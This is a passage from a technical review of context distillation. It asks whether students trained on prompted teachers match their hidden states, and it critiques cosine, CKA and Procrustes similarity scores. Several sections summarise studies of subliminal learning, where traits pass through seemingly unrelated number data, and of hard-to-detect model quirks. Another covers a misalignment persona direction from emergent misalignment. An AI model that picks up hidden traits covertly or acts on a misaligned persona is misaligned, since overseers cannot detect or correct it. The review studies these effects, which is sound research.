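Adapters from ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with adapters from activation matching, whether or not training on correct answers followed the matching. Adapters from activation matching alone overlapped with those from the two-stage version by about 39% on average. Mishra and colleagues conclude that training on outputs practically cannot reach the subspaces that activation matching finds.

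This claim is too strong. The two-stage adapter starts as the activation-matching adapter, so much of their overlap comes from that starting point, and in many cases the second stage barely changed the model. The near-zero scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison between two runs of the same method. Two random 8-dimensional subspaces of a 2,048-dimensional space overlap by 8/2,048 on average, or 0.4%. If the overlap between two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random starts were close to that, we would learn little about activation matching from the near-zero scores.

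Adapters from related runs can resemble each other. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared adapters from students whose teachers had extra information in their context. Within one dataset, the average cosine between weight updates was 0.57 when the information had the same content but a different source, and 0.26 when it had the same source but different content. Across datasets it was 0.03. Given these results, near-zero overlap between two methods that used the same examples is somewhat surprising. But the students in that paper all trained with the same kind of loss, and a cosine between whole updates depends mostly on the largest changes, whereas subspace overlap counts all directions equally.

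Different weights can also compute the same thing, as the exact constructions in the previous section showed, so the activation scores are better evidence for this view than the adapter scores.

### Subjects early, answers late

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* is an earlier comparison of how prompted and fine-tuned models arrange questions relative to each other. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) used 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. They ran Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with up to five worked examples in the prompt. They also fine-tuned the models on question-answer pairs and tested them without examples. The fine-tuning continued until accuracy was comparable to that of the five-example prompt, which makes the comparison fairer.

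They recorded the hidden state of the last token before the answer, which gives one point per question at each layer. They then estimated how densely the points lay around each question and treated every statistically reliable peak in density as a cluster. To interpret the clusters, they used the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of the same items and is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. Since the clusters depend on distances between points within a single model, rotating all of a model's hidden states would not affect the result.

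With five examples in the prompt, the clusters in the early layers of Llama3-8b matched the subjects of the questions with an index of up to 0.82. At layer 4, 75 of the 77 clusters drew more than 80% of their questions from one subject, and related subjects such as physics and chemistry were near each other. Without examples, the index stayed below 0.27. In these layers, the fine-tuned model was much like the one without examples, with fewer clusters and more mixing of subjects.

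In the second half of the network, the order reversed. The fine-tuned model formed a few large clusters, most of them dominated by one answer letter, and the index of how well the clusters matched the answers reached about 0.25. With examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the index stayed below 0.05. Doimo and colleagues also measured the share of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same after fine-tuning. It fell from about 0.5 to 0.3 between layers 13 and 17 of Llama3-8b, so training had changed the later layers most.

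This looks like the student in the French example that changes mainly its last layers. But the early clusters have a simpler explanation, which limits how far the result carries over to a fixed system prompt. MMLU supplies five worked examples for each subject, so when the prompt includes them, every astronomy question follows the same astronomy examples, and the last token can attend to them. A fixed system prompt is the same for every question, so it could not separate astronomy from law in this way, and a student distilled from that prompt would have no such clusters to reproduce.

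The difference in the later layers may also depend on the model. In Llama3-70b, the answer index was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and between 0.35 and 0.40 with examples in the prompt. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the two methods converge in larger and more accurate models, at least in the second half of the network.

### Correct answers and the teacher's answers

A more basic problem with both studies as evidence about context distillation is that their main comparisons used models trained on correct answers. Context distillation trains a model to match the prompted model's probabilities, which can require different hidden states than correct answers do.

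If the teacher assigns a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, distillation loss is lowest when the student also assigns 0.7. If the correct label is "positive", the loss on labels keeps falling as the model's probability rises to 1.0. Training on labels therefore pushes a model to become more confident than the prompted teacher, which probably explains part of the difference in calibration.

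The two losses conflict when the teacher is wrong. Qwen3-4B with four examples in its prompt classified 30% of news articles correctly, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. A model that learned the correct labels well would answer differently from the prompted model on most of the articles, so its activations should also differ, at least in the layers that determine the answer. The average similarity scores include the news articles.

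Fine-tuning also did not produce equal behaviour on several tasks. On film reviews, the fine-tuned Qwen model was 20 points less accurate than the prompted one, so the difference in their activations is unsurprising. The science questions come closer to a fair test because accuracy and calibration were nearly the same, but the similarity scores are averaged over all datasets, so they don't show how similar the activations were on those questions alone.

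Mishra and colleagues did train models on the prompted model's outputs. In one version the targets were its written responses. In another they were its token probabilities on those responses, which is off-policy context distillation. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-1B (the instruction-tuned version for mathematics):

| Training target | School mathematics (GSM8K), 4 examples | Film reviews (SST-2), 8 examples |
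|---|---|---|
| No training, examples in the prompt | 34.6% | 77.0% |
| Correct answers | 22.8% | 53.5% |
| Prompted model's responses | 28.2% | 52.3% |
| Prompted model's probabilities | 36.1% | 55.9% |
| Prompted model's responses and activations | 37.0% | 66.9% |

On mathematics, the distilled student did slightly better than its teacher and came within a point of the student that also matched activations, so training on outputs alone gave most of the benefit of activation matching. On film reviews, the distilled student remained far behind, though its calibration error was 0.16, compared with 0.38 for the student trained on responses. One likely reason is that a film review provides only one token with a training target, while a mathematics solution provides up to 200.

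The mathematics student would be good for comparing hidden states, because it performed about as well as its teacher and learned only from the teacher's probabilities. But Mishra and colleagues report only accuracy and calibration for the students in these experiments, not activation similarity. Their low similarity scores come from models trained on correct answers.

### Equal behaviour with different activations

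*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models with the same behaviour can differ inside. The team used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to identify each quirk from activations on unrelated text. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

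Investigators with the oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time in students that had learned the same quirks from those models' responses, even though each student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the cases that were repeated, so chance probably does not explain the gap.

Equal behaviour here means only that one quirk appeared equally often. The two models could still assign quite different probabilities to most tokens, and a quirk that is hard to find may be in the activations in a less recognisable form. Szablewski and colleagues also trained students from prompted teachers, but they deliberately used different base models for teacher and student, so the hidden states of the two can't be compared directly.

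### Students that learn only from a prompted teacher

No published study appears to compare the hidden states of an ordinary context-distilled student with its teacher's, token by token. The closest measurement comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt saying that it loved cats, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence with a recognisable reference to cats and fine-tuned the original model on 10,000 of the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%.

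The teacher and student had the same base model, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs. Blank and colleagues measured the prompt shift and the training shift at the marker that opens the model's reply, using a neutral system prompt as the baseline for both. They averaged each shift over many inputs and took the cosine between the two averages. This cosine rose steadily during training for every trait tested. For students of a neutrally prompted teacher, it stayed at about 0.1.

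The shared direction also affected behaviour. When the researchers reset the student's activations along its average training shift to the base model's values, they removed more than half of the learned trait. This is evidence against a strong version of the view that training on outputs leaves the student internally different from its teacher. Gradient descent can reproduce part of a prompt's effect on hidden states, even when the training data are numbers that seem unrelated to the prompt.

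But training does not always give the student the teacher's direction. Blank and colleagues repeated the training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each parameter separately. The students reached a similar training loss but acquired neither the teacher's direction nor its preference for cats. Fine-tuning all the weights did not transfer the preference either. The internal result therefore depended on the path the optimiser took, even at a similar training loss.

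A match in one direction can also miss an important part of the prompt. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on number sequences from teachers that loved, hated or merely thought about owls or the colour crimson. They used a model that also processes images, and measured how far its representations of unrelated pictures had moved towards those of pictures showing owls or crimson. The movement was similar for all three kinds of teacher, so the measurement reflected the topic of the prompt but not the attitude. The students' answers did reflect the attitude, since they named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

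Both experiments compare averages over many inputs, so they would miss differences between individual tokens, and cosine similarity does not measure the size of the shifts. Their unusual training data may also favour a match. The word "cat" never appears in the number sequences, so the student cannot learn to write it by imitation. A general shift towards the teacher's state is one of the few changes that would help it predict the numbers. In ordinary context distillation, the training text contains the desired behaviour, so the student can learn it by imitation without such a shift.

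## Students trained to match the teacher's hidden states

Blank and colleagues' student models acquired part of their teacher's internal shift from outputs alone, but the result depended on the optimiser. Researchers who take a third view train for a match instead of expecting one. They add a distance between the student's and the teacher's hidden states to the loss, much as Mishra and colleagues did with attention outputs in IA2. In most of this work, the teacher's context contains a document or worked examples instead of a system prompt.

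### A target at every layer

Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025), in *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, wanted a model to answer questions about a document that is no longer in its context. They train a separate low-rank adapter for each document. The teacher is the base model with a passage from the document in its context, and the student is the same model with the adapter but no passage. Both process the same further text, and the loss is

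$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{T}\,\|\,p^{S}\big) + \sum_{\ell} \frac{\|h^{T}_{\ell} - h^{S}_{\ell}\|_1}{\|h^{T}_{\ell}\|_1},$$

where $T$ marks the teacher and $S$ the student. The first term is the usual context-distillation loss. The second adds up the absolute differences between the two models' hidden states at each layer, then divides by the size of the teacher's. If the teacher's state is $(4,-2,2)$ and the student's is $(3,-2,3)$, the differences sum to 2 and the teacher's entries to 8, so the layer contributes 0.25. Without the division, layers with large activations would dominate the sum. Caccia and colleagues argue that the second term gives each layer's adapter a more direct signal, since the output loss reaches an early layer only through all the later ones.

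In the simpler version, the further text is the next passage of the document. In the other, the base model writes summaries of the passage, or questions and answers about it, and these become the training text. The researchers tested both versions on QuALITY and NarrativeQA. QuALITY has four-option multiple-choice questions on documents of about 5,000 tokens. NarrativeQA's documents average 60,000 tokens, and its answers are scored with Rouge-L.

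| Method | NarrativeQA, Phi-3 (3B) | QuALITY, Phi-3 (3B) | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no document | 12.1 | 26.6% | 12.5 | 27.8% |
| Ordinary training on the document | 15.2 | 26.4% | 17.9 | 27.0% |
| Deep Context Distillation, next passage | 21.2 | 28.7% | 24.5 | 31.1% |
| Deep Context Distillation, summaries and questions | 25.8 | 34.0% | 27.3 | 39.0% |
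| Base model, document in the prompt | 21.0 | 33.1% | 38.0 | 46.0% |

With Llama, the best students gained about 60% of what the base model gains from having the document in its prompt. The Phi-3 students beat the prompted model, but this version of Phi-3 has a context window of only about 4,000 tokens, so most of the documents wouldn't have fit in it.

We can't isolate the effect of the hidden-state term from the table, because distillation also gave the student the teacher's output probabilities. Caccia and colleagues tested the two terms separately on a smaller set of NarrativeQA documents, using Phi-3 and summaries. Training on outputs alone scored 21.7, training on hidden states alone scored 18.8, and combining them scored 23.1. The hidden-state term therefore added 1.4 points on 20 test documents. This gain disappeared when they added a second adapter trained to answer questions. The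 score was then 32.3 whether or not the first adapter had learned from hidden states.

### Adapters generated from the context

Training an adapter for every document is slow. In *SADA*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train a network to generate an adapter for a context in one pass. The network compresses the frozen base model's attention outputs on the context into a fixed-size memory, which it then turns into low-rank weight changes. They chose attention outputs because of an approximate version of the rank-one identity.

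Gao and colleagues' motivation came from StreamAdapter, an earlier adapter generator. At each layer, they measured the mean squared distance between the hidden states of a model with a StreamAdapter adapter and those of the same model with the full context. The distance stayed low when the adapted model answered correctly but rose sharply in the deeper layers when it answered incorrectly. They call this divergence hidden-state collapse and conclude that training on outputs is not enough.

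The correlation does not show that distance causes errors. If a question depends on one date in a long report and the adapter has lost that date, the answer will probably be wrong, and the hidden states will lack the information that the full-context model retrieved. The lost date causes both the error and some of the distance, and reducing the overall distance might not restore it. Differences in difficulty between contexts could produce the same correlation across a dataset, since a long, dense context probably changes the full-context model's states more and is also harder to compress.

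Part of the correlation in the last layers is automatic, because different answers require different final hidden states. A more informative test would compare questions of similar difficulty and use layers well before the model's answer is determined.

Changing the loss while keeping the questions fixed is a better causal test, and SADA's ablations do this for one of its two training stages. In the first stage, a network trains on books, compressing the oldest tokens into an adapter as the model moves through the text, while the teacher keeps the full text. The loss combines the squared distance between hidden states with the KL divergence between outputs. The second stage uses tasks such as classifying sentiment, with up to 20 worked examples as the context. The last two examples stay in the student's prompt and the adapter replaces the rest, so this student is not entirely prompt-free.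 This stage keeps the hidden-state distance in the loss but replaces the KL divergence with a loss on correct answers.

Removing the hidden-state term from the second stage lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the kinds of task used in training and by 0.8 points on new ones. Matching the teacher's hidden states more closely therefore seems to help a little. The full benefit may be larger, because every variant had already trained on hidden states in the first stage.

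Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, also generate adapters from documents. Their hidden-state loss is one minus the cosine between teacher and student, with more weight on later layers. The three sets of ablations look alike:

| Method and measure | Full loss | Without hidden-state term | Without output term |
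|---|---|---|---|
| Caccia and colleagues, Rouge-L | 23.1 | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, F1 | 36.1 | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, accuracy on familiar tasks | 87.4% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, accuracy on new tasks | 57.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |

The output term is the KL divergence in the first two rows and the loss on correct answers in the last two. In every row, removing the output term did more damage than removing the hidden-state term.

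Chen and colleagues' results are more favourable to hidden-state matching when broken down by dataset. They trained on questions from one dataset and tested on that dataset and three others. The hidden-state term raised the average F1 by only about 0.3 points on the familiar dataset, but by about 2.5 points on the other three. We would expect this if the student learned a shortcut from output training that worked on familiar questions, and the hidden-state target discouraged it. The evidence is modest, though, and their student has an advantage over an ordinary distilled student because its input keeps a placeholder token for each token of the document, which gives its attention heads something to attend to in the document's place. In a smaller model, deleting the placeholders lowered the average F1 from 28.3 to 23.3.

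The distances that remain after training can also be misleading, because a state can be close to the teacher's in most respects and still lack the one fact that a question needs. Gao and colleagues compared SADA with the full-context model on summarising government reports and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. In the deepest layers, the mean squared distance was 10.7 for the summaries and 12.1 for the questions, a difference of only 14%. But SADA kept 73% of the full-context score on the summaries and 56% on the questions. Its wrong answers were often of the right type, such as an incorrect date when asked when a film's director died.

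### Matching steps instead of positions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) think that exactly matching the teacher's hidden states is the wrong target. They use on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, with a verified solution to each problem in the teacher's context. Their method, Privileged Hidden Flow (PHF), supplements the usual output loss with a loss on how the hidden state changes from one token to the next in the student's attempt.

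At each layer, the method selects up to 128 tokens from the attempt and computes the direction of each step between neighbouring selected tokens:

$$d_i = \frac{h_{i+1} - h_i}{\|h_{i+1} - h_i\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dir}} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\big(1 - d_i^{S}\cdot d_i^{T}\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of selected tokens. A second term compares the angles between all pairs of steps, so that two steps that are parallel in the teacher should also be parallel in the student. A third compares how steps in one layer relate to steps in the next.

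Suppose the teacher's states on three tokens are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the student's are $(5,5)$, $(6,5)$ and $(6,6)$. Every student state is far from the teacher's, but in both models the state moves one unit along the first axis and then one along the second, so the loss is zero. Li and colleagues want this tolerance because hidden states drift during training. Their teacher is a running average of the student, so its states move as well, and a loss on exact positions would train the student toward targets that keep shifting.

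This argument is weaker for ordinary context distillation, where the teacher is usually the frozen base model and its states on a given text do not change. But exact matching has another problem in their setting, because the teacher's states may depend on a solution that the student has never seen and cannot always work out. *AIDE* (2026), which trains a model to coach motor skills, similarly uses a teacher that has access to an expert's performance. It describes exact reproduction of the teacher's features as "neither possible nor desirable", and adding a loss to match them slightly worsened the generated text. This obstacle is much smaller with a fixed system prompt, since the student can learn a prompt that never changes.

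PHF's tolerance is a serious limitation for our question. If a prompt adds the same vector to every token's state, all the steps stay the same, so the step-based loss is zero even for a student that has not learned the vector. The student might still learn it from the output loss, but PHF's hidden-state loss would neither encourage this nor show whether it had happened. A prompt-difference vector should capture this kind of constant shift, such as one for "answer in French".

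Compared with training on outputs alone, PHF raised average accuracy on three mathematics competitions from 40.8% to 43.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 61.9% to 63.4% for the 4B model and from 64.3% to 65.9% for the 8B model. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to about two problems out of 90. PHF's components were less reliable separately, and matching only the directions of steps produced lower accuracy than output training in two of the three models.

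These results do not show that steps are a better target than positions. The ablations covering all three model sizes don't include exact matching, which Li and colleagues acknowledge remained competitive in some settings. They also say they have not shown that the hidden-state target contains information beyond the teacher's output probabilities.

### When the measurement is also the target

If the training loss includes the distance between the student's and teacher's hidden states, a small distance on the training inputs mainly confirms that the optimiser worked. Everyone would expect that result, whatever they think output training does. If the student trained only on outputs, a small distance would be evidence against the view that output training leaves its internals different from the teacher's.

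Optimising a similarity score can raise it without producing the property it is supposed to indicate. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random numbers to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains, using several similarity scores. One was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two systems arrange the same inputs relative to each other. In one dataset, CKA approached its maximum of 1 while the optimised numbers contained less information than the recordings about whether the animal was attending to colour or motion. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the data vary most, and some of the task information was in directions with less variation.

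CKA can also fall with little change in a model's behavior. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their CKA fell, but their predictions remained very similar. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), reports that researchers could set the CKA between layers to chosen values with almost no effect on what the model did.

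A student has less freedom than Cloos and colleagues' random numbers, because it has to compute its states from the question, with one set of weights for all questions. A low distance on new inputs is therefore real evidence that the weights have learned to produce something close to the teacher's states. But a raw distance, like a raw cosine, can look good before any training. If the teacher's state is $(100, 1)$ and the unprompted base model's is $(100, 0)$, the normalised distance that Caccia and colleagues use is already about 0.01. A more useful measure divides by the prompt shift:

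$$r = \frac{\|\Delta^{\text{train}} - \Delta^{\text{prompt}}\|}{\|\Delta^{\text{prompt}}\|}.$$

This is 1 for the untrained model and 0 for a perfect match. In the example, it correctly shows that the base model has made no progress.

The new inputs should also differ from the training inputs in ways that matter. If the French student trained on questions about nature, requests for computer code or long conversations would be a stronger test than more questions about nature. Researchers could also leave some layers out of the loss and measure the distance there. But neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a match in an omitted layer may follow almost automatically from a match in the layer before it. A match without the prompt also may not hold when the prompt is restored, since Wang and colleagues' students often did worse with it.

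*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) gives an example of why the choice of inputs matters. It compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers that was trained on GPT-2's outputs and ordinary text. On short children's stories, corresponding layers had an average CKA of 0.92 and an average cosine similarity of 0.98. Both models were also given sentences in which two people go somewhere and one hands something to the other, and had to name the recipient. GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. The similarity scores were averaged over whole stories, so the loss of one specific ability would barely change them.

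Even when the distance is low on the right inputs, later layers may not be able to use the state. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OPMD*, tested this with teachers and students of different sizes, which need a learned map between their hidden states. They inserted mapped teacher states into the student while it solved mathematics problems. The insertion could severely disrupt the student's answers when the map had been trained to minimise the squared distance to the student's own states, but accuracy rose substantially when the map had been trained to improve the student's output. A context-distilled student normally has the same architecture as its teacher and needs no map, but it could have the same problem if the small remaining errors lie in directions that later layers depend on. To test for this, researchers have to intervene on the states and observe how the answer changes.

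## What similarity scores show and what they miss

Some researchers cite low similarity scores to argue that a student trained on its teacher's outputs still differs from it internally. Others train the student to match the teacher internally and cite high scores. Both groups assume that a score computed from hidden states is evidence about mechanism. How far that is true depends on the formula, because each score misses some kinds of difference. One of the most popular scores does not change when the same vector is added to all of a model's hidden states, which is the simplest effect a prompt could have on them.

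### Four scores

For a single token, let $u$ be the student's hidden state and $v$ the teacher's. Cosine similarity, which Mishra and colleagues used for attention outputs, compares their directions. Relative error compares their positions:

$$e(u,v) = \frac{\|u-v\|}{\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so doubling the student's state doesn't change it. Relative error is zero only if the two vectors are identical, but its size depends on what we divide by.

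The other two scores compare whole sets of states. Put the student's states on $n$ tokens into the rows of a matrix $X$ and the teacher's into $Y$, then subtract each column's mean to get $X_c$ and $Y_c$. Linear CKA, which became a standard way to compare networks after *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y_c^\top X_c\|_F^2}{\|X_c^\top X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c^\top Y_c\|_F}.$$

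It is high when the inputs have the same arrangement relative to each other in both runs, wherever the points lie. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one set to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining gap:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|X_cR - Y_c\|_F = \sqrt{\|X_c\|_F^2 + \|Y_c\|_F^2 - 2\|X_c^\top Y_c\|_*}\,,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) converts this distance into a similarity score, $1 - d/\|Y_c\|_F$.

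| Change to all of the student's states | Cosine | Relative error | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double them | unchanged | changes | unchanged | changes, unless one rescales both sets first |
| Rotate them all in the same way | changes | changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Add the same vector to each | changes | changes | unchanged | unchanged |

CKA's tolerance of rotations is useful when two models have different coordinates or even different widths. Dasgupta and Cohn (2025), in *Improving Language Model Distillation through Hidden State Matching*, use CKA as a loss to train students that are narrower than their teachers. In ordinary context distillation, the teacher and student already share coordinates, so ignoring rotations helps little and can hide important differences between their activations.

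### Raw states and shifts

The earlier example had base state $(10,0,0)$, teacher state $(10,1,0)$ and student state $(10,0,1)$. The table extends it to the untrained base model and two other possible students.

| State | Raw cosine with teacher | Error divided by teacher's length | Error divided by prompt shift ($r$) | Cosine between shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, $(10,0,0)$ | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.00 | undefined |
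| Student, $(10,0,1)$ | 0.990 | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Student, $(10,0.5,0)$ | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Student, $(10,3,0)$ | 0.982 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 1 |

The raw cosines are all above 0.98, so they barely distinguish a student that has moved halfway to the teacher from one that has moved in an unrelated direction. The scaled error $r$ distinguishes them clearly, and it also shows that the student at $(10,0,1)$ is further from the teacher than the base model was before training.

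The cosine between shifts is not enough either. The student at $(10,3,0)$ has exactly the right direction but has moved three times too far. If the training shift is $k$ times as long as the prompt shift and $c$ is the cosine between them, then

$$r^2 = 1 + k^2 - 2kc .$$

For a given positive $c$, the error is smallest when $k=c$, where $r = \sqrt{1-c^2}$. A cosine of 0.70, the average that Skianis and Likas reported for their edited models, therefore leaves an error of at least 0.71 times the prompt shift.

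Comparing shifts has pitfalls of its own. Dai and colleagues supported the idea that prompting resembles gradient descent with a cosine of this kind, between the changes that worked examples and fine-tuning made to attention outputs. They found that it was much higher than the cosine with random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, traced part of the similarity to a processing step. Dai and colleagues had scaled each state to unit length before subtracting. Suppose the base state is $z$, and two unrelated changes $r_1$ and $r_2$ are orthogonal to $z$ and to each other, with $\|r_1\|^2=\|r_2\|^2=3\|z\|^2$. Both new states have length $2\|z\|$, so the normalised shifts point along $r_1 - z$ and $r_2 - z$. Their cosine is

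$$\frac{(r_1-z)\cdot(r_2-z)}{\|r_1-z\|\,\|r_2-z\|} = \frac{\|z\|^2}{4\|z\|^2} = 0.25,$$

although the changes have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average cosine over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then repeated the measurement on transformers with random weights, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt. On five datasets the cosines ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, about the same as the trained model's 0.04 to 0.17. Some agreement between shifts therefore comes from the architecture or from the subtraction.

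### Changes that CKA cannot detect

If a prompt adds the same vector $b$ to every state, the mean of the states also moves by $b$. Subtracting the mean removes it again:

$$(x_i + b) - (\bar{x} + b) = x_i - \bar{x}.$$

In the French example, if the prompt worked by adding one "French" vector to every token, centring would remove that vector, and CKA between the untrained base model and the teacher would be exactly 1, a perfect match. Many researchers think prompts work roughly this way, and steering a model by adding a prompt's average shift in activations relies on it. This probably isn't the whole effect, since Woo and colleagues found that a constant bias alone recovered none of the benefit of worked examples.

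Scores that ignore rotation can also miss differences between shifts that vary by question. Suppose that on question $i$ the base state is $(a_i,0,0)$, the teacher's is $(a_i,s_i,0)$ and the student's is $(a_i,0,s_i)$. A quarter turn of the last two axes maps all the student's states onto the teacher's, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0, but the two shifts are orthogonal on every question. A later layer that reads only the second coordinate would get the prompt's signal $s_i$ in the teacher and nothing in the student.

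This matters for the largest study of how system prompts change hidden states, *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026). The study ran 17 models on 100 questions, with and without 20 system prompts. It computed CKA across the tokens of each question, averaged it over questions, and counted the layers where the average fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, 50.3% of layers fell below this threshold with prompts that assigned a persona, and 44.5% did with formatting instructions. Only 7.3% did with safety instructions, about the same as the 4.9% with near-empty prompts.

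A linear classifier could still tell which of five categories a safety prompt belonged to from the difference between the prompted and unprompted states. Its accuracy averaged 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode a safety instruction at every layer without restructuring their computation in response.

A nearly constant shift would produce the same two results. A safety prompt could add one vector to every token. A classifier would easily recognise this vector, and CKA would stay near 1. The vector could also be large and strongly affect whether the model refuses a request. Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that refusal depends on a single direction. Their measure of a prompt's effect size does not rule out such a shift, because they define it on centred states too. Reporting the average prompt shift next to CKA would show whether safety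 prompts have little effect.

They also offer Procrustes distance as a check on CKA, since the two scores had a correlation of 0.99. But both centre the states and ignore rotations, so they would miss the same differences. The correlation between CKA and cosine similarity was 0.03.

### Directions with more and less variance

Hidden states usually vary far more along some directions than others, and this can make two vectors look similar mainly because both have a large component along a high-variance direction. Whitening rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, the whitened cosine is

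$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma^{-1}u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}} .$$

The vectors $u=(2,1,0)$ and $v=(2,0,1)$ have a raw cosine of $4/5 = 0.80$. If the states' standard deviation is three times as large along the first axis as along the others, whitening divides the first coordinate by three, and the cosine falls to $\frac{4/9}{4/9+1} = 0.31$.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found a drop of this size in Qwen2.5 models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Their "persona direction" is the average activation on misaligned responses minus the average on aligned ones. They compared this direction between models built on pretrained Qwen2.5 and models built on the instruction-tuned version,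 and found a raw cosine of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine of about 0.31. They conclude that the two directions share something real, but much less than the raw cosine suggests.

The whitened score is not always the right choice, because it gives directions with tiny variance as much weight as any other, even if they are mostly noise or no later layer uses them. Estimating $\Sigma^{-1}$ also requires many more states than dimensions, or some regularisation. A student's similarity to its teacher is more convincing if it appears in both the whitened and unwhitened scores.

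CKA has the opposite tendency. Dasgupta and Cohn explain that it sums the squared overlaps between the two runs' principal directions, weighting each overlap in proportion to the product of the two directions' variances. A direction with a tenth of the largest variance in both runs therefore gets a hundredth of the largest weight. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that this weighting is why CKA tracked models' errors on unfamiliar data poorly. Procrustes distance performed well on most of the paper's tests.

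The very large first-token states described earlier can therefore dominate CKA. Suppose 100 ordinary tokens have states of length 10 and the first token has a state of length 1,000. CKA will be above 0.999 even if the ordinary tokens' states are unrelated random vectors in the two runs, because the first token's state is far from all the others in both runs.

Too few inputs can also inflate the score. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random matrices when the states have many more dimensions than samples. For independent Gaussian entries, its value is roughly $d/(d+n)$, where $d$ is the width and $n$ is the number of samples. With one state for each of 100 questions in a model of width 4,096, noise scores about 0.98. A debiased version of CKA, which Faumi and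 Sumanathilaka used for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, corrects this bias.

### Baselines

The most basic comparison is between the teacher and the unprompted base model, because a student would get this score if training had changed nothing. For a typical safety prompt in Usama and Chang's study, CKA between the prompted and unprompted runs was at least 0.95 in more than 90% of layers, so a student that scored 0.97 against such a teacher might have learned nothing. Both scores have to be computed on the same inputs, because absolute CKA values depend on the evaluation data (*Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, 2026).

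Researchers also need at least one more student, trained on the same teacher with a different random seed. If the two students' shifts are as far from each other as from the teacher's, the gap between student and teacher may be ordinary variation between training runs. Drake and Eberstadt's results show that a single run can mislead. In their first run, full fine-tuning on insecure code moved activations further against the persona direction than on secure code, by 0.05 in cosine. Over four seeds, the difference averaged only 0.008, with a spread of 0.032, so the apparent effect disappeared.

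Comparison with an unrelated prompt helps separate what the student learned about its teacher's prompt from what any prompt would do. Suppose the French student's shift has a cosine of 0.45 with its teacher's prompt shift and 0.40 with the shift from "explain your reasoning in English". Most of the match is then not specific to French. Random vectors are too easy a baseline, because their cosines in 4,096 dimensions are typically within 0.02 of zero, while Blank and colleagues' students of a neutrally prompted teacher already reached about 0.1.

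A further check that takes almost no extra work is to shuffle the questions and compare the student's shift on each one with the teacher's shift on a different one. If the average cosine barely falls, the match consists mostly of one direction common to all questions, and the student may not have learned how the prompt's effect depends on the question.

### Equal outputs with different states

Even a well-calibrated score may not reflect how a model behaves. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, add to earlier evidence that researchers can change CKA with little effect on a network's behaviour. One weakness, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures*, is that moving a subset of the points can change the score a lot.

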